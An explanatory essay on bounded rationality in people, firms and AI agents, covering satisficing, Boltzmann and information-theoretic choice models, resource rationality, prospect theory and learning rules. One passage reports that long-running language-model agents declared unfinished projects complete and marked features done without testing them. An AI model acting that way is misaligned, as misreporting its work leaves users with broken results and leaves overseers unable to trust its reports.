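# Bounded rationality and learning in people, AI systems and organisations, and what they mean for AI alignment

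## What bounded rationality is, and the three kinds of agent it describes

Bounded rationality is goal-directed choice by an agent with limited information, computation and time. An agent here is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal, so the idea applies to a person looking for a flat, a company setting its prices and a computer program that writes software. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who worked on economics, public administration, psychology and early artificial intelligence, developed the idea in the 1950s in opposition to the then-standard account of human choice in economics. The term dates from 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

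### The perfectly rational agent

Simon was criticising the idea of "economic man", the decision-maker of economic theory. This agent knows all its options, foresees the consequences of each, and can compute which one best gets it what it wants. Its preferences are also consistent. It can rank any two outcomes or call them equal, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences meet these two conditions and two more about gambles, it behaves as if it gave each outcome a number (its utility) and chose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

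Even some who built on this theory found it too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's 1967 worry that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate it to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people perform these computations when they make ordinary decisions of any complexity. He allowed that the unconscious mind might calculate better than the conscious mind, but saw no reason to assume that it does.

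Milton Friedman defended the classical theory in 1953 by arguing that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic as long as its predictions are good enough for the purpose. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) replied that researchers can test the assumptions by directly observing how people decide. He added that the theory's successful predictions are weaker evidence for it than they seem. People generally buy less of a good when its price rises, but Gary Becker, who was sympathetic to the classical theory, had shown that many decision rules, including irrational ones, lead to the same result because a price change alters what a household can afford.

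Simon wanted to replace economic man with a standard of rationality fitted to the information and computing power an agent has, and to the environment it lives in. He treated limits inside the agent as constraints like any others, so an animal's capacity to calculate restricts what it can choose just as its top speed restricts what it can do. Whether a choice is rational then depends on what the agent could have known and worked out at the time.

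Calling people boundedly rational is different from calling them irrational. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) contrasts Simon with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who catalogued systematic errors in human judgement from the 1970s on. Tversky and Kahneman kept the perfect maximiser as the norm and attributed departures from it to flaws in the mind. Simon studied situations where the conditions for maximising do not hold.

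### Selling a house

Simon's best-known example is a person selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He regards $15,000, in 1950s money, as an acceptable price. He values every satisfactory price at 1 and every unsatisfactory price at 0, rather than giving each possible price its own value. If the first three offers are $13,500, $14,200 and $15,600, he refuses the first two and accepts the third. He never learns whether a fourth buyer would have paid $18,000, and he doesn't need to estimate how likely that was.

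Simon first called this way of choosing "satisficing" in 1956. It means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. The threshold for a good-enough option, here $15,000, is called the aspiration level. Simon took that idea from psychologists such as Kurt Lewin, who had studied how people set their own goals and react to reaching or missing them.

The saving in effort can be very large. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, looking for any line of play that led to a clearly won game rather than for the best one. Eight moves by each player allow roughly 10^24 legal variations, and he had to examine fewer than 100. Two positions are a small sample, and he offered the figure as a rough estimate.

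Much then depends on the threshold, or aspiration level, which Simon proposed moves with experience. It rises when an agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it finds them with difficulty. The house seller starts with a rather high figure. A month without a serious bid brings it down, while several offers close to it in the first few days may persuade him to raise it. Lowering the level after each failure also ensures that the search ends, because some offer eventually meets it. An agent can also respond to failure by keeping its aspiration level and widening the search. A stubborn seller might advertise in the next town before he cuts the price.

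Simon himself raised an objection to the rule. If $16,000 and $25,000 both count as satisfactory, the rule treats them as equal, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. His main reply is that the seller seldom gets to choose between them. When someone offers $16,000, the seller must accept it or wait for a better offer that may never come. If both offers arrived on the same day, Simon's seller would take the higher one. Simon also suggested that sorting offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory can be a fair approximation for someone who cares little about extra money beyond a certain point. That defence is weaker here, because the $9,000 difference is more than half the price the seller was hoping for.

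The reply about timing is sound, but the seller still has to choose a good threshold. In a town where offers of $25,000 are common, a seller who accepts $15,000 has set his threshold too low. Simon showed in an appendix that the best threshold on any given day is the price the seller can expect if he waits and sets his later thresholds equally well. Calculating it requires almost complete knowledge of how likely each offer is on every later day, which an ordinary seller lacks. A perfectly rational seller therefore also uses a threshold, but differs from the satisficer in how he sets it.

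Artinger and colleagues reviewed more than sixty years of research and reached a compatible view on when the objection succeeds. Satisficing typically does worse than optimising when an agent knows all the options and their probabilities. But a simple threshold rule can beat much more elaborate methods when the agent cannot know these, or when no person or machine could compute the best answer in reasonable time.

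### A shopper, a car dealer and a software agent

Simon wrote about "organisms", but he hoped his definitions would also help explain how organisations behave, and perhaps suggest how to design computers. There are now examples of all three kinds of agent to study.

For a shopper, the aspiration level is the highest price she is willing to pay. To study how this limit changes, van Baal (2026), in *The Consumer’s Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, had 428 people buy unnamed products from simulated online sellers. They visited sellers one at a time, paid a small sum in experimental money for each visit, and stated their limit before the first visit and after every price they turned down. The limit rose by 35 cents for each euro that the lowest price so far was above it, and fell by 78 cents for each euro that the lowest price was below it. On these estimates, a shopper who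 was willing to pay 600 euros and finds nothing under 800 raises her limit to about 654 euros. The increase would be larger if people did not also tend to lower their limits as they searched.

The estimate for downward moves is imprecise, and the participants were playing for a chance at a 20-euro voucher, so none of their own money was at stake. Another possible explanation is that a perfect calculator who was unsure of market prices would also raise her limit after seeing high ones, because they are evidence about the market. The aspiration-level rule fitted the data better than a rough version of this explanation, though van Baal does not regard the comparison as conclusive. Under either explanation, the price a person will accept depends partly on the prices sellers have shown her.

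A firm can behave much like the man with the house. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, tracked two BMW models on a large German used-car website for fifteen months from December 2010, and interviewed 55 dealers. The typical dealer lists a car well above the cheapest comparable offer, holds that price for a while, and changes it if the car has not sold. Artinger and Gigerenzer classify 97% of 628 dealers as using a rule of this kind. That figure must include most of the 117 dealers who kept a single price for each car, since only 511 changed their prices regularly.

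The rule explains why a dealership might charge different prices for nearly identical cars, which looks like a mistake. One of the two researchers, shopping for a car, found two practically identical BMWs at the same dealership, one over 10% cheaper than the other. Under the rule, this happens when one car has been on the lot longer and has already had its price cut. In the data, 14% of cars had a match at the same dealership on the same day at a different price. Sellers who are trying to find out what buyers will pay, one car at a time, will do this quite often, but it is hard to see why sellers who already knew would do it.

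The third kind of agent, the language-model agent, is newer. It is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. One of its clearest limits is memory. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and most complex projects do not fit into one. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), an engineering post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares this to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

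A summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes how agents failed in practice. Some attempted too much at once, ran out of context halfway and left broken, undocumented code. In other cases, an agent in a later session found the partial work and reported the whole project as finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

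In Simon's terms, a software agent that reports success too early has stopped its search at too low a threshold. The house seller bears the consequences of the price he accepts, but the software agent acts for a user, who may have had a much higher standard in mind.

Some computer scientists now apply Simon's standard to AI systems. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do. It treats choices such as when to stop or when to call in a human supervisor as decisions about how to use limited resources. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes the context window as directly analogous to the limits on human thinking. The analogy is useful but incomplete, because an engineer remembers some of the previous day's work, while the agent in Anthropic's comparison has only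 the files that earlier sessions left.

### Wants, actions and answers

A reward function is a rule that gives each state or action a number to represent what an agent wants. The seller's sorting of prices into 1 and 0 is a very simple example. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The seller's policy might be to accept any offer of $15,000 or more and to lower that minimum by $500 after every week without a sale.

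Inferring what an agent wants from what it does is risky. Suppose a neighbour sees the man sell his house for $16,000. The man may place no value on money beyond $15,000. He may want as much money as he can get but not have known that someone would pay $25,000. Or he may have been tired of showing the house to strangers. The sale looks the same in each case, so the neighbour cannot tell from it what the man would want next time.

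Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the intentions and interests of the people it should serve. A system that acts for the man has the same problem as the neighbour. If it copies what he did, it will repeat his mistakes. If it assumes that he chose perfectly, it will conclude that he does not care about another $9,000. If it treats the sale as an error and corrects for it, it may override a man who knew what he was doing and wanted to be done with it.

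In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

That is fairly clear when one person does one thing, but less clear when several parties are involved. Suppose a car dealership has a language-model agent write its advertisements. The agent relies on incomplete notes from an earlier session and lists a damaged car as accident-free. The manager has forty other listings waiting, so he approves this one after a glance, and a customer buys the car. The dealership has a checking procedure that usually works, and the company that trained the model never saw the notes. The agent, the manager, the dealership and the company can each point to something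 they did not know or had no time to check.

This raises the questions of how an AI should be built if the people it serves choose imperfectly, and who is accountable when several limited agents cause harm together.

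## Models of choice under limited information and computation

The house seller's threshold determines when he stops searching, but not how often an agent with limited information and computation will choose badly or how much thought a decision deserves. Later models address these questions with more mathematics and differ in where they place the agent's limit.

### Boltzmann-rational choice

The simplest model leaves the agent's goals alone and adds noise to its choices. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(beta × value), where exp is the exponential function. For an option a with value V(a):

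P(a) = exp(beta × V(a)) / (sum of exp(beta × V(b)) over all options b)

Beta is the agent's precision. When beta is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as beta grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. If two options are worth 1 and 0, their exponentials at beta 1 are 2.72 and 1, so the agent picks the better one 2.72/3.72 of the time, or 73%. At beta 3 the exponentials are 20.1 and 1, and the agent picks the better one 95% of the time.

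The choice probabilities depend only on the gap in value between the options. If two options are worth 1 and 0.9, an agent with beta 3 picks the better one 57% of the time. Mistakes are therefore common when the gap is small and rare when it is large, which seems reasonable for people. The model doesn't separate the causes of mistakes, so beta combines the effects of haste, inattention and ignorance.

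The formula comes from work in mathematical psychology on choices between a few distinct options, and it predicts poorly when some options are nearly the same. The ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available, so the formula counts each near-copy as a separate option. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group saw an obstacle with one path round the left and an equally long path round the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same obstacle with two more paths on the right, and 41% went left. The Boltzmann model, fitted to the first group, predicts 23% for the second. A rival model that discounts similar options predicts 47.5%, and the difference between that and 41% could easily be chance, though the second group had only 37 people.

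A single beta also poorly describes a person who is careful with some decisions and careless with others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes letting beta vary with the situation. This can describe more kinds of behaviour, but as long as beta is positive, the best option is still the most likely choice in every situation.

### Paying to depart from a default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from a trade-off and arrive at a similar formula. Their agent begins with a default policy q, the probabilities with which it would choose before giving the matter any thought. Thinking turns q into a new policy p, and the further p is from q, the more the thinking costs. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) over all options x. It is zero when the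 two policies are the same. The agent maximises its expected value minus this cost:

sum of p(x)V(x) − (1/beta) × sum of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

A large beta means that thinking takes little effort. Ortega and Braun justify the logarithm with three assumptions: the effort of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how probable the result was beforehand, less probable results take more effort, and the effort of successive steps adds up. Only a logarithm satisfies all three. For example, singling out one of four equally likely options takes twice as much effort as singling out one of two, because the options have to be halved twice.

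To find the best policy, define a candidate p* by reweighting the default:

p*(x) = q(x) exp(beta × V(x)) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives V(x) = (1/beta) × (log(p*(x)/q(x)) + log Z). Putting this in place of V(x) in the agent's objective, the terms in q cancel and leave:

(1/beta) × log Z − (1/beta) × sum of p(x) log(p(x)/p*(x))

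The first term does not depend on the agent's policy p. The second subtracts the divergence of p from p*, which is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. So the best policy is p*, the default reweighted by exp(beta × value).

If the default gives every option the same probability, q drops out and p* is the Boltzmann formula. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that this gives the noisy model a rationale, since a Boltzmann-rational agent then starts out indifferent and makes the best use of limited effort. An uneven default produces something more like habit. Suppose a commuter takes the bus nine days in ten without thinking about it, and the train would be better by 1. She takes the train 23% of the time at beta 1 and 69% of the time at beta 3. Someone with no habit would take it 73% and 95% of the time, respectively.

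*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) shows that a random search yields the same probabilities. The agent draws options from its default one at a time and accepts each with probability exp(beta × (its value − the highest possible value)). With two equally likely options worth 1 and 0 and a beta of 3, it always accepts the better one when drawn and accepts the worse one 5% of the time. It ends up with the better option 95% of the time, after about two draws on average. This is satisficing with a probabilistic threshold. However, the agent has to know an upper limit on value before it has looked at the options. If it guesses 2 when the highest value is 1, its choice probabilities stay the same but the search takes about twenty times as long.

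The model also reduces every kind of effort to one quantity, the amount of information processed. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) defends this by arguing that the use of any resource must rise with that amount. But this links the measure only weakly to actual effort. Going from complete uncertainty to the right answer about whether a number is prime counts as the same amount of information processing whether the number is 7 or has 300 digits, although the larger number takes far more computation to check.

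Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, found further trouble in data from a game about sharing. In each of 20 rounds, four players received 40 tokens each and chose how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each token returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it, and a purely selfish player would give nothing. Contributions drifted down, but most players changed their expected contribution by less than five tokens from one round to the next. (Some of this steadiness may be an artefact, because Evans and colleagues took each player's policy to be the average of past choices, and averages move slowly.)

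The divergence handles such behaviour badly. If a player's default is to give exactly 20 tokens, the divergence is infinite whether the player switches to giving 21 or none, because the default assigns zero probability to both. Evans and colleagues propose using the Wasserstein distance instead, which multiplies the amount of probability an agent moves by how far the agent moves it. Switching from 20 to 21 is then a distance of 1, and switching from 20 to 0 is a distance of 20. They showed that the measure stays finite and well behaved on the data, which is a good reason to try it, but they did not test whether it predicts people's choices better.

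### Choosing a program instead of an action

An agent that takes the effort of thinking into account seems to need to decide how long to think. That decision also takes thought, so the agent needs to decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end. In Ortega and colleagues' formal version of the problem, subtracting a penalty for thinking from the value of each policy gives a new quantity to maximise, but maximising it perfectly takes further effort that the penalty doesn't include. They avoid the regress by assuming that something interrupts the agent at a moment it cannot foresee. To an observer, the agent then seems to have traded value against effort, although it never calculated that trade-off.

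Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, offer another solution by asking which program is best for a given machine. A program is bounded-optimal if its expected score, over the environments the machine will face, is at least as high as that of any other program the machine can run. Any deciding how long to decide happens inside the program and uses the machine's time, so the program's score already accounts for it. The designer, rather than the agent, has to check that the program is the best one. The designer's search may take a great deal of computation, which the definition leaves out, but the search takes place before the agent has to act.

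One of their illustrations is a mail-sorting machine that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. In a small numerical example, an agent has three procedures it can run:

| Procedure | Quality of its answer | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| B | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| C | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the agent uses the best answer it has finished by then. Running C alone scores 0.21 on average, because C has only a 30% chance of finishing in time. Running A and then B scores 0.25, and no other sequence does better. There is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between two and seven seconds, when only A's answer is ready, and a 30% chance that it falls later, when B's is ready too. On a machine twice as fast, C alone scores 0.455, which is the best score of any sequence.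 The best sequence for a given problem therefore depends on the hardware.

Finding the best program is much harder outside such small examples. Russell and Subramanian considered chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. The number of programs that fit in it has about 20 million digits, and they said they could not yet identify the best one. They expected the strict standard to be hard to meet for more complex agents, so they suggested a looser one. Under it, a program qualifies if running it on a machine faster by some fixed factor would let it match any rival in sufficiently complex environments. Almost three decades later, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and judged bounded optimality to be arguably the best framework of its kind, but still often difficult to attain.

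### Resource rationality

An essay on Edge, an online magazine, applies the same standard to people. Human choices depart systematically from probability theory and expected utility, yet people remain among the best examples of intelligent action, so those theories may be the wrong standard. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set out a similar research programme, called resource rationality, in 2020. Researchers assume that the mind makes good use of limited computation, then work out which errors would follow.

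Their best-known example is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to the figure a person started from. Suppose a woman is guessing the size of a concert audience. She starts from last year's 200, but her evidence supports 232. Each round of thinking halves the remaining gap, taking her from 200 to 216, 224 and then 228. She loses one cent for each person her guess is off by, and she values the effort of each round at three cents. The third round is worth the effort because it saves four cents, but a fourth would save only two, so she stops at 228. A friend with the same evidence who started from 264 would stop at 236. Both have used their effort well, but their estimates are still biased towards their starting points.

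In real life she can't know how large the remaining gap is, so at best she can use a stopping rule that does well on average over many estimates. This brings the account close to bounded optimality. The account also predicts that people will adjust further when errors do more harm and stop sooner when time is more valuable.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky took a different approach to human error. Their prospect theory, published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles, but does not address whether their way of choosing saves effort.

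In prospect theory, people value outcomes as changes from a reference point, which may be their current wealth or an aspiration level. A seller who expected $14,000 treats an offer of $15,000 as a gain of $1,000, while one who expected $16,000 treats it as a loss of $1,000. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that they weigh 2.25 times as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a 2024 meta-analysis found a weaker effect, with a mean ratio of 1.97 and a median of 1.69.

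The difference between these estimates can change a decision. Suppose a person is offered a coin toss in which she wins €200 or loses €100, an average gain of €50. With a ratio of 2.25, the possible loss counts as 225 against a gain of 200, so she refuses. With a ratio of 1.97, the loss counts as 197, so she narrowly accepts.

That sum leaves out two other parts of the theory. People become less sensitive to changes the further they are from the reference point, so the first €100 of a gain or loss matters more than the tenth €100. They also give too much weight to probabilities below roughly one in three and too little to those above it. In a hypothetical game of Russian roulette, people would pay more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both changes lower the risk by the same amount.

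The original version of prospect theory could predict that people would choose a gamble over a plainly better one, and the 1992 version corrected this. The effects the theory describes also depend on the setting. Eldad Yechiam and colleagues report experiments with small stakes or repeated choices in which people showed no loss aversion, and the distortion of probabilities seems to disappear when people learn the odds by sampling outcomes rather than from a description. Prospect theory is therefore a good summary of how people respond to certain described gambles, but it does much less to explain which limit of the mind makes them respond that way.

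### Heuristics that fit their environment

In resource rationality, a shortcut gives up some accuracy to save effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a shortcut can be more accurate than a thorough method, and so would be worth using even if thinking took no effort.

One of their rules, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable clue and moves to the next clue only if the first does not separate them. Another, tallying, counts the clues for and against and gives them all equal weight. Robin Dawes used an equally crude rule in the 1970s, subtracting how often couples fought from how often they had sex to predict whether they would call their marriages happy. Only two of thirty happy couples had a negative score, while all twelve unhappy couples did. Linear regression is more elaborate and estimates the best weight for each clue from past cases.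 In tests on many data sets, take-the-best and tallying both predicted new cases better than regression, particularly when there were few past cases to learn from.

Ignoring information can make predictions more accurate, and it helps most when data are scarce. A method's bias is the distance between its average prediction, across many samples of data, and the truth. Its variance measures how much its predictions vary from sample to sample. The average squared error is the bias squared, plus the variance, plus noise that no method can remove. A flexible method with no bias and a variance of 9 has an error of 9 before noise. A rigid method that ignores some information, with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, has an error of only 5. With three times as much data, the variances might fall to 3 and 0.33, giving errors of 3 and 4.33, and the flexible method would be more accurate.

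The sum of bias and variance terms holds for squared error. If every error counts equally, whatever its size, bias and variance combine differently and the argument needs reworking. A bigger difficulty is that no single simple rule predicts well on all the standard data sets, although some simple rule does on almost every one. People who rely on such rules still need a way to pick the right one, and a bad choice could outweigh the benefit of using a simple rule.

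### Can resource rationality excuse any error?

A critic might object that resource rationality can justify any choice, however foolish, as optimal by declaring that every alternative would have taken too much effort to work out. The mathematics does allow this, since Ortega and colleagues note that for any policy, someone can construct an objective that the policy maximises. Research practice adds to the suspicion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people's behaviour differs from what researchers have calculated to be optimal, one traditional response is to change the goal or the constraints in the calculation.

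The reply is that experiments can test a theorist's assumptions about costs. An experimenter can pay people for accuracy and charge them for time. If the woman at the concert loses two cents per person instead of one, a fourth round of thinking saves four cents, and she should move from 228 to 230. If she stops at 228 no matter what is at stake, she is not economising on effort. Costs estimated in one task should also predict what people do in another.

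The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* that a heuristic may fail in a laboratory and still be rational where people normally use it, but that evidence of frequent failure under those normal conditions would count against it. He defends mistakes that people could have avoided only by wasteful methods, so his defence does not cover a mistake that an equally easy method would have prevented.

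In Kahneman and Tversky's taxi problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was Blue. Most people put the probability that it was Blue at 80%. But out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Blue ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Green ones for Blue, so the textbook answer is 12 in 29, or 41%. Some philosophers dispute this reading of the question. People may answer 80% because they don't want to do the arithmetic for an imaginary accident. If they gave the same answer with a calculator and good money at stake, that would be a poor explanation, and a better one might be that they don't know the method or understood the question differently.

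The objection therefore holds when researchers infer the costs from the same choices they use those costs to explain, but not when they measure or set the costs separately, because the theory can then turn out to be wrong.

### Random and systematic error

In the earlier example, a coin toss wins €200 or loses €100. If people value money in proportion to its amount and are Boltzmann-rational with any beta above zero, each of them accepts the bet more than half the time. Some will refuse by mistake, but in a group of a thousand the majority will almost certainly accept, so the majority's choice indicates which option is better for them.

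If the same thousand people weigh losses at 2.25 times gains, most refuse the bet, and asking more people only makes the pattern clearer. Anchoring works the same way, since people who all start from 200 will on average guess too low. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for this reason that noise alone cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally, and that inferring their values from their actions requires richer models of their limits.

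Averaging many choices removes random error, but correcting a systematic error requires knowing its direction and size. With loss aversion, one also has to decide whether it is an error at all. Someone who would suffer more from losing €100 than she would enjoy winning €200 is right to turn down a bet with an even chance of either.

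## How agents with limited means learn from experience

The models of choice described so far take an agent's values and habits as given. An agent mostly learns these from experience, and its means of learning are also limited. The simplest learning rules store one number for each option. More demanding rules compare the agent's results with what other choices would have earned, or test many hypotheses against each other.

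### Learning from surprise

The prediction-error rule keeps an estimate of how rewarding something is and corrects it by a fraction of each surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of 0, has a learning rate of 0.1 and receives a reward of 1 on every trial. The first surprise is 1, so the estimate rises to 0.1. The second surprise is 0.9, so the estimate rises to 0.19. Each trial reduces the gap between the estimate and the reward by a tenth. After ten trials the gap is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and the estimate is about 0.65.

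The learner doesn't have to remember individual trials, but its learning rate has to balance speed against sensitivity to chance. At a rate of 0.5, the estimate would reach 0.999 after ten trials. But if the reward depended on a coin toss, a single win would raise a correct estimate of 0.5 to 0.75 at that rate, compared with 0.55 at a rate of 0.1. High rates suit a world that changes quickly, and low rates suit a stable but noisy one.

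Aspiration levels can also follow the prediction-error rule. The price limits of van Baal's shoppers did so, with a learning rate of 0.35 for bad news and 0.78 for good news.

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner used a rule of this kind in 1972 to explain blocking. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then presents a tone with the light before the food, the animal learns little about the tone. Under the rule, animals learn from surprise, and the food is no surprise because the light already predicts it.

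In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague connected the error signal to dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. In monkeys, dopamine neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. This pattern matches the surprise term in the rule, if a change in expected future reward also counts as a surprise.

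Recordings alone cannot show that the signal causes learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does by repeating the blocking experiment with rats and activating their dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, which they would otherwise have largely ignored. Dopamine neurons also respond to other things, such as movement, so they probably signal more than prediction error.

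### Reinforcement in repeated games

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, modelled players who repeat what has paid off. Each player has a number for each strategy, called its propensity. When a strategy earns a payoff of x, the player adds x to that strategy's propensity and leaves the others unchanged. The chance of choosing a strategy is its share of the total propensity.

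If two strategies have propensities of 10 each, a payoff of 5 raises the chance of repeating the successful one from 50% to 60%. If both have grown to 100 over a long history, the same payoff raises it only to 51%. Learning is therefore fast at first and slower later, as psychologists have often found in people and animals. The player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent or what the other strategies would have earned.

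Roth and Erev compared the model with experiments in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 1,000 tokens, and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. If both players care only about money and reason perfectly, the proposer gets nearly everything, because the responder prefers even 5 tokens to none. In a market game, nine buyers bid for one object, and under the same assumptions the seller gets nearly everything.

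Play in the market game soon matched the prediction. By the tenth round, the share of offers at the highest feasible price ranged from almost 40% to over 70% across countries. In the ultimatum game, the most common first demand was 500 tokens in all four countries. By the tenth round it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 600 in Israel and was split between 550 and 600 in Japan.

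The model reproduced both patterns when it started from the players' early behaviour. The update rule may explain why. Accepting 5 tokens adds only 5 to a responder's propensity to accept, so responders learn slowly to accept small offers. A proposer earns nothing when a responder rejects a large demand, but may earn 500 from a modest one. Proposers can therefore learn to demand less before responders learn to accept small offers.

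Reproducing known results is easier than predicting new ones. Erev, Roth and colleagues (*Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, 2007) generated 40 two-player games at random and had each pair of people play one of them for 500 rounds, at four cents a win. They fitted models to some games and predicted play in others. Their reinforcement models use the prediction-error rule to update propensities and the Boltzmann formula to choose between strategies.

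They then asked how many other pairs one would have to watch playing a game to predict how a new pair would play as well as each model did. For the first 100 rounds, the number was just over 37 for the best reinforcement models. It was less than one for Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction of game theory, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Equilibrium did slightly better in the last 100 rounds, but its number was still below two, compared with more than ten for every other model.

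People repeat what worked, but they also act on what they expect others to do. In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter asked players what they expected their opponents to do. A model based on these stated beliefs predicted the players' choices, and how they changed from round to round, far better than a reinforcement model did. The belief model had an advantage because it used the players' own forecasts, but those forecasts could hardly have helped so much if players had ignored them.

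### Regret and multiplicative weights

An agent that can see what its other options would have earned can learn from those outcomes too. Its regret is how much more it would have earned by always choosing the option that turned out best overall. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per step falls to zero over time.

Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, illustrate learning from experience with an investor who predicts each morning whether a stock will rise or fall, and loses a dollar whenever she is wrong. She can consult n experts, who may or may not know anything. Because the majority may usually be wrong, she starts by giving every expert a weight of 1, and each day follows one expert chosen at random with probability proportional to weight. Each evening she multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by 1 − eta, where eta is a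 learning rate of at most a half. With an eta of 0.1, an expert who has made ten more mistakes than another has 35% of the other's weight.

A short argument limits her losses. Let L be her expected number of mistakes and m the number made by the best expert:

1. If her chance of error on some day is p, the experts who are wrong that day hold a share p of the weight. The total weight therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − eta × p, which is at most exp(−eta × p). It starts at n, so it ends at no more than n × exp(−eta × L).
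2. The total is at least the best expert's own weight, (1 − eta)^m.
3. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives L ≤ m + eta × m + (ln n)/eta.

Over T days m is at most T, and setting eta to the square root of (ln n)/T gives:

regret ≤ 2 × square root of (T × ln n)

With ten experts and 1,000 days, the limit is 96 more mistakes than the best expert makes, or about one every ten days. Over 100,000 days it is 960, or about one every hundred days. Consulting 1,000 experts instead of ten raises the 1,000-day limit only to 166. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, put the true worst case lower, at the square root of (T × ln n)/2 for T days and n experts, or about 34 mistakes in the first example.

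The argument requires no assumptions about the stock. It holds even if an enemy who knows the weights chooses each day's price movement, as long as the enemy cannot predict the investor's random draw. Without that randomness, an enemy could force her to make about twice as many mistakes as the best expert.

A close variant called Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−eta × loss). It then follows an expert with probability proportional to exp(−eta × the expert's total past loss), which is the Boltzmann formula with eta as beta. Choices that look like noise may therefore be part of a good learning method.

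Low regret does not guarantee good decisions. If every expert is wrong half the time, the investor may be too. The comparison also assumes that her choices do not affect how the world behaves, which is reasonable for a small investor but not for someone facing an opponent who reacts.

### When several learners meet

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much that assumption can matter. Two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other 0. Suppose a learner's partner starts by cooperating and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner that always cooperates earns 3 a round, but has a regret of 2 a round because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5. A learner that always defects earns only 1 a round after the first, but has no regret because cooperating against the same moves would have earned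 less.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, studied what happens when every player learns from regret, using a finer measure than overall regret. A player who has just played action j works out, for each alternative k, how much more she would have earned by playing k instead every time she played j. She switches to a better alternative with probability proportional to that gain, and otherwise plays j again.

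If everyone does this, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. Obeying traffic lights is a simple example. When one driver sees green and the other red, neither gains by disobeying as long as the other obeys. Learners don't need a traffic light, because the history they have all seen can coordinate them. A Nash equilibrium is the special case of a correlated equilibrium where the players' choices are independent.

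The chance of staying put is essential. Two people who meet in a corridor and step aside in the same direction may both move back to the other side and keep blocking each other. If each sometimes stays put, they soon get past.

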